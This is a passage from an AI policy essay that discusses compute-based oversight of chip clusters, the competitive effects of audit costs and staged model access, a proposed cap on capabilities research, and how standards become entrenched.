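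The figures also cast doubt on international agreements that would verify compliance by monitoring large clusters of chips. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Another commenter replies that Anthropic's statement covered only "most" of its models, so its strongest may have used more compute. Compute is still useful for estimating how many copies of a model a company can run, and Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Regulators would therefore learn more from monitoring a company's total computing power than from the size of a single training run.

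### Precautions that are hard to remove

A precaution can itself become entrenched. Suppose each new model needs a $5 million audit. That is 0.1 per cent of annual revenue for a company with sales of $5 billion, but 10 per cent for one with sales of $50 million. If small developers give up, customers have fewer alternative suppliers, which makes exit plans harder to write. Exempting small companies helps, but they may also train dangerous models if the necessary compute keeps falling. A public fund for audits would preserve competition better, at taxpayers' expense.

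Staged access also gives its first recipients an advantage. A bank that gets a security model two months before its rivals can fix its systems first, and may then support keeping the programme small. Publishing the admission criteria, and a date by which the developer must widen access or explain why it hasn't, would make it harder to keep the programme small.

Larsen and Dean's proposed cap on capabilities research would slow the growth of AI's abilities, but it would have a different side effect, making dependence on AI grow faster. In their illustration, a company that cuts capabilities research from 64 to 19 per cent of its computing power raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 per cent. Customers would get more AI, probably at lower prices, and more firms might reorganise around it. The cap would therefore need to come with exit plans.

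Standards are the hardest precautions to undo. Once hundreds of auditors know how to measure training compute, they have a reason to defend that metric even if it no longer identifies dangerous models. A regulator can reduce this risk by putting the aim in the law and the metric in an annex that it can replace each year. It should also regularly test the metric against cases where the right answer is already known. For example, a threshold fails this test if it does not cover the models behind the Hugging Face attack.
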